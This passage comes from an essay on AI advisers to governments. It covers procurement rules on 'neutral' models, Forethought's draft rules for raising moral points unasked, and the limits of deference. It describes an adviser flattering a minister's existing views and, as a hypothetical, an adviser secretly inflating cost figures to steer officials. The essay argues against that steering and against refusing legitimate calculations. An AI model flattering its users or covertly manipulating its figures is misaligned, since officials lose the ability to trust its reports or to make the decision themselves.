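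For models that had already gone through post-training, instructions mattered more than the additional training. One such model expressed the target value in about 3 percent of its answers at first, 4 percent after the additional training, and 54 percent when the instructions asked for it. This suggests that a ministry that writes its own instructions can strongly influence the values a model expresses, although the models were small and a trait like empathy is very different from a weight on foreign losses. The tendency toward validation is more worrying for government, because a minister who already wants the reserve may get an adviser that agrees with her.

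### What governments require when they buy a model

Governments can also set values through their purchasing rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, but must not buy ones that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas (Federal Register, 2025).

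The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan. It also forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires every new contract for a language model to include both principles. Sellers must provide at least the rules for acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests and the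 standing instructions that tell a model how to respond when the evidence is contradictory or open to interpretation. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has gone further in draft contract terms. In March 2026 it published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for all its AI contracts. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) warns that contractors who broke the principles might have to pay for shutting a system down. The March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*,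 the June version drops this qualification, so contractors would have to ensure that the system complies.

OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems but doesn't require them to, so advice on war may fall outside them. The guidance also expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The order fits the accountability argument in one way, because an elected president is deciding what his government's advisers may do. But it describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI. Supporters can say that voters chose a president who held this view, while critics can object that a standard singling out one side's ideas isn't neutral. They can both be right, since a government may have the authority to set a standard that isn't neutral. Calling the result the administration's values would be clearer, because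 the next administration may choose different ones.

### Whether a model can be neutral

No model can make a recommendation about the reserve that is free of value judgments. Someone has to decide how much weight to give the neighbors, and a weight of zero is as much a value judgment as a weight of one.

Splitting the difference doesn't work either, because the advice then depends on which dispute the adviser splits. If the adviser gives the neighbors a weight of 0.5, the reserve is worth 8.0 billion and the adviser rejects it, which satisfies only the people who would have rejected it anyway. If the adviser instead takes the midpoint between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, 3.45 percent, the result narrowly favors building.

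Trying to avoid ideology can bring in a different value judgment. OMB doesn't define "ideological", so a cautious developer has to guess what counts. It might worry that an American agency will regard extra weight on poor people's losses as a form of "equity", and train its model to count every dollar the same. British officials have used such weights as ordinary economics, and leaving them out favors projects that protect expensive property.

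A model can meet a narrower standard of equal treatment. OMB mentions tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester could ask the model to assess the reserve as a left-wing government's proposal, and then as a right-wing government's, with the same figures. If the advice changes, the model is favoring a party. But a model could pass this test while applying the same unstated discount rate to both proposals.

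The most useful standard is the order's exception, which allows a judgment that the user asked for or can readily see. Under that rule, a developer could let its model recommend the reserve on the condition that the neighbors count in full, as long as the condition appears next to the recommendation. OMB doesn't explain what "readily accessible" means, and a note on page 40 would probably not help a minister. The order forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally, so a leaning that a model picked up by accident from preference data could change the advice just as much without breaking the rule.

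### Raising moral considerations unasked

An AI adviser that applies a minister's values faithfully may still notice something she has left out. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research note from an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, offers draft rules for this situation. Under these rules, the model should advise rather than decide. It may raise a moral consideration the user didn't ask about, but it should do so openly, for example by saying it is flagging the point separately. It shouldn't present the point as an answer to the question or push the user toward a view. It should be more willing to speak up the higher the stakes and the more receptive the user.

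In one of Forethought's scenarios, an aide to an American senator must choose two or three health bills to prioritize. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state, and a pandemic preparedness bill does badly on both counts. In the model answer, the adviser first recommends bills that fit her criteria. It then mentions separately that the pandemic bill could matter enormously, admits that the bill offers little political benefit, and returns to the original question.

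The note also compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on four such scenarios. A couple of the models mentioned the benefits of the pandemic bill only in passing. When the head of an AI company asked whether to pause development after safety warnings, the models mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely addressed whether the executive should be making the decision alone. This is weak evidence about how models behave in general, because the author spent a couple of days on the project, wrote the ideal answers and judged the models against them. The author calls the conclusions very tentative.

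Suppose the minister asks the adviser to count only losses at home. The reserve is then worth 6.0 billion, and the adviser recommends not building it. Forethought's rules would allow the adviser to add one sentence noting that the reserve would also prevent average losses worth 4.0 billion today in neighboring states. The recommendation would stay the same, but the minister would know how much benefit her choice leaves out.

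The objection is that she may have excluded the neighbors deliberately, and a reminder in every briefing would then become pressure. Scale is also a problem. If one model advises hundreds of legislators' aides and mentions pandemics to all of them, its developer has influenced the legislature's agenda in a way that no single human adviser could. Openness doesn't remove this influence, because the developer still decides what is important enough for the model to mention.

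Forethought's draft tells the model to hold back a point if the user might find it preachy or irrelevant. A minister who dislikes hearing about effects on foreigners would therefore hear about them less often than one who already cares. It would be better for the cabinet to decide in advance what an adviser must always report, such as expected deaths, harm abroad and effects beyond 30 years. The adviser would then be answering a standing request, so no minister could avoid the information by seeming annoyed.

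### Deference and its limits

Forethought argues that once the model has raised its concern, it should usually help even if it still disagrees, because the decision belongs to the user. The exception is a request that breaks the model's rules against causing harm. In another scenario, an executive wants to justify giving a safety team very little computing power. The model states its disagreement and then helps him explain the allocation honestly.

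The case for strict deference is that nobody gave the model authority to do anything else. A civil servant who thinks the reserve is a mistake can argue against it, but she has to carry out the decision or resign. A model's moral views may also be side effects of training that change with the writing task, as Trhlik and colleagues found for the value models put on lives. If a model could override officials whenever it was confident, they would have no protection when it was wrong.

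But strict deference would also require the adviser to help a minister plan a reserve that denies food to an ethnic minority. Human staff may refuse such orders, and in many countries they have a legal duty to refuse clearly criminal ones. Governments have historically needed thousands of people to carry out atrocities or seize power illegally, and some of those people refused. Replacing them with obedient AI systems would remove that check. Anthropic's constitution gives this as a reason for Claude to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately.

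The accountability argument supports this limit, because it justifies deferring to officials on the ground that others can remove or overrule them. A leader who asks how to cancel an election is trying to end that accountability, so the argument gives the adviser no reason to obey.

Refusing is also very different from changing the advice. If an adviser openly refuses to plan the discriminatory reserve, officials know it has refused, and the press or a court may find out too. If it secretly inflates the cost so that they give up the plan, they can no longer trust any of its figures. An adviser that may refuse but never deceive therefore leaves accountable officials more control over the decision than one that quietly steers them toward a better outcome.

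The hardest question is who should set the limits on what an AI adviser will do. Developers mainly set them today, so a company may end up refusing a request from an elected government. Writing the limits into law or public contracts would be better, although the government signing the contract may be the one that needs limiting. Whoever writes the limits should keep them few and publish them. Giving no weight to neighboring countries' interests is controversial, but it isn't a crime against those countries, and an adviser that refused to do a calculation on that basis would be taking over a choice that belongs to the cabinet.

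### Arrangements that put officials in charge

Some governments already require people to make the value judgments themselves. In Ireland, the minister for enterprise told parliament that staff in his department may use AI for research, first drafts and support for decisions, The Irish Times reported. But they "must make their own value judgments" and be open about any significant use, and they remain fully responsible for the result. Other Irish departments are stricter. The finance department's interim strategy bars staff from using AI to write memos to the government, while the children's department requires staff to disclose AI-generated content.

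*Using AI ethically and sustainably*, draft guidance from Britain's Government Digital Service, similarly tells officials to use their own judgment and be ready to explain any decision they make with AI.

These rules assign responsibility correctly, but they depend on staff recognizing value judgments. An official can't replace the weight on the neighbors with her own if the draft doesn't mention it. The Irish rule would work better if departments also had staff ask for the calculation and test it with other values. Even then, a junior official's own values have no better democratic claim than the model's. She needs to know which judgments she may make and which should go to a minister.

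A finance ministry can settle some of these value judgments for the whole government. It can set discount rates and publish standard values for saving a life or an hour of travel time, as New Zealand's Treasury does for many effects in a spreadsheet called CBAx. A department could put these figures into its AI adviser's instructions and check that the adviser uses them. Standard values make projects comparable, but they also give the finance ministry a lot of power, and a mistake in one value will affect every decision that uses it.

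The remaining choices need a record that shows who made them. For the reserve, it might look like this:

| Choice | Value adopted | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | The finance ministry's published rate | Finance minister |
| Weight on neighbors' losses | 1 | Cabinet |
| Risk attitude | Go by the average outcome | Cabinet |
| Goal and options | Lowest average loss; full reserve, half-size reserve or none | Minister responsible for the reserve |
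| What counts as a past crisis | Written definition | Chief statistician |

Each entry should also state what would reverse the advice. Otherwise officials may accept the recorded judgments without considering alternatives, as they might with a pre-filled form.

Britain's ministerial direction is a working precedent. The most senior official in a department is personally responsible to Parliament for its spending. If she thinks a proposal is poor value for money, she must ask the minister for a written instruction before going ahead, and the instruction goes to the national auditor and a parliamentary committee. In 2020, the head of the tax authority asked for one because he couldn't be sure that a plan to subsidize restaurant meals during the pandemic was good value. The finance minister, Rishi Sunak, gave it. The policy went ahead, and everyone could see that he had chosen it without the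 usual assurance. A cabinet could require a similar instruction whenever a minister departs from the published values, or whenever the advice depends on a value nobody has approved.

Such records would also give a legislature something specific to review. Under a 1996 law, the US Congress can overturn a new federal regulation, but it votes on the regulation as a whole, not on the discount rate behind it. A legislature could instead debate the standard values once every few years and have a committee examine individual records. Secret defense advice would need a closed committee, and in an emergency the review would have to come after the decision. The Irish rules became public in a similar way, after Ged Nash, an opposition member, asked one department after another how it used AI. He could ask about their policies because he knew they used AI, but he would need a record showing that a briefing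 counted the neighbors in full before he could ask why.
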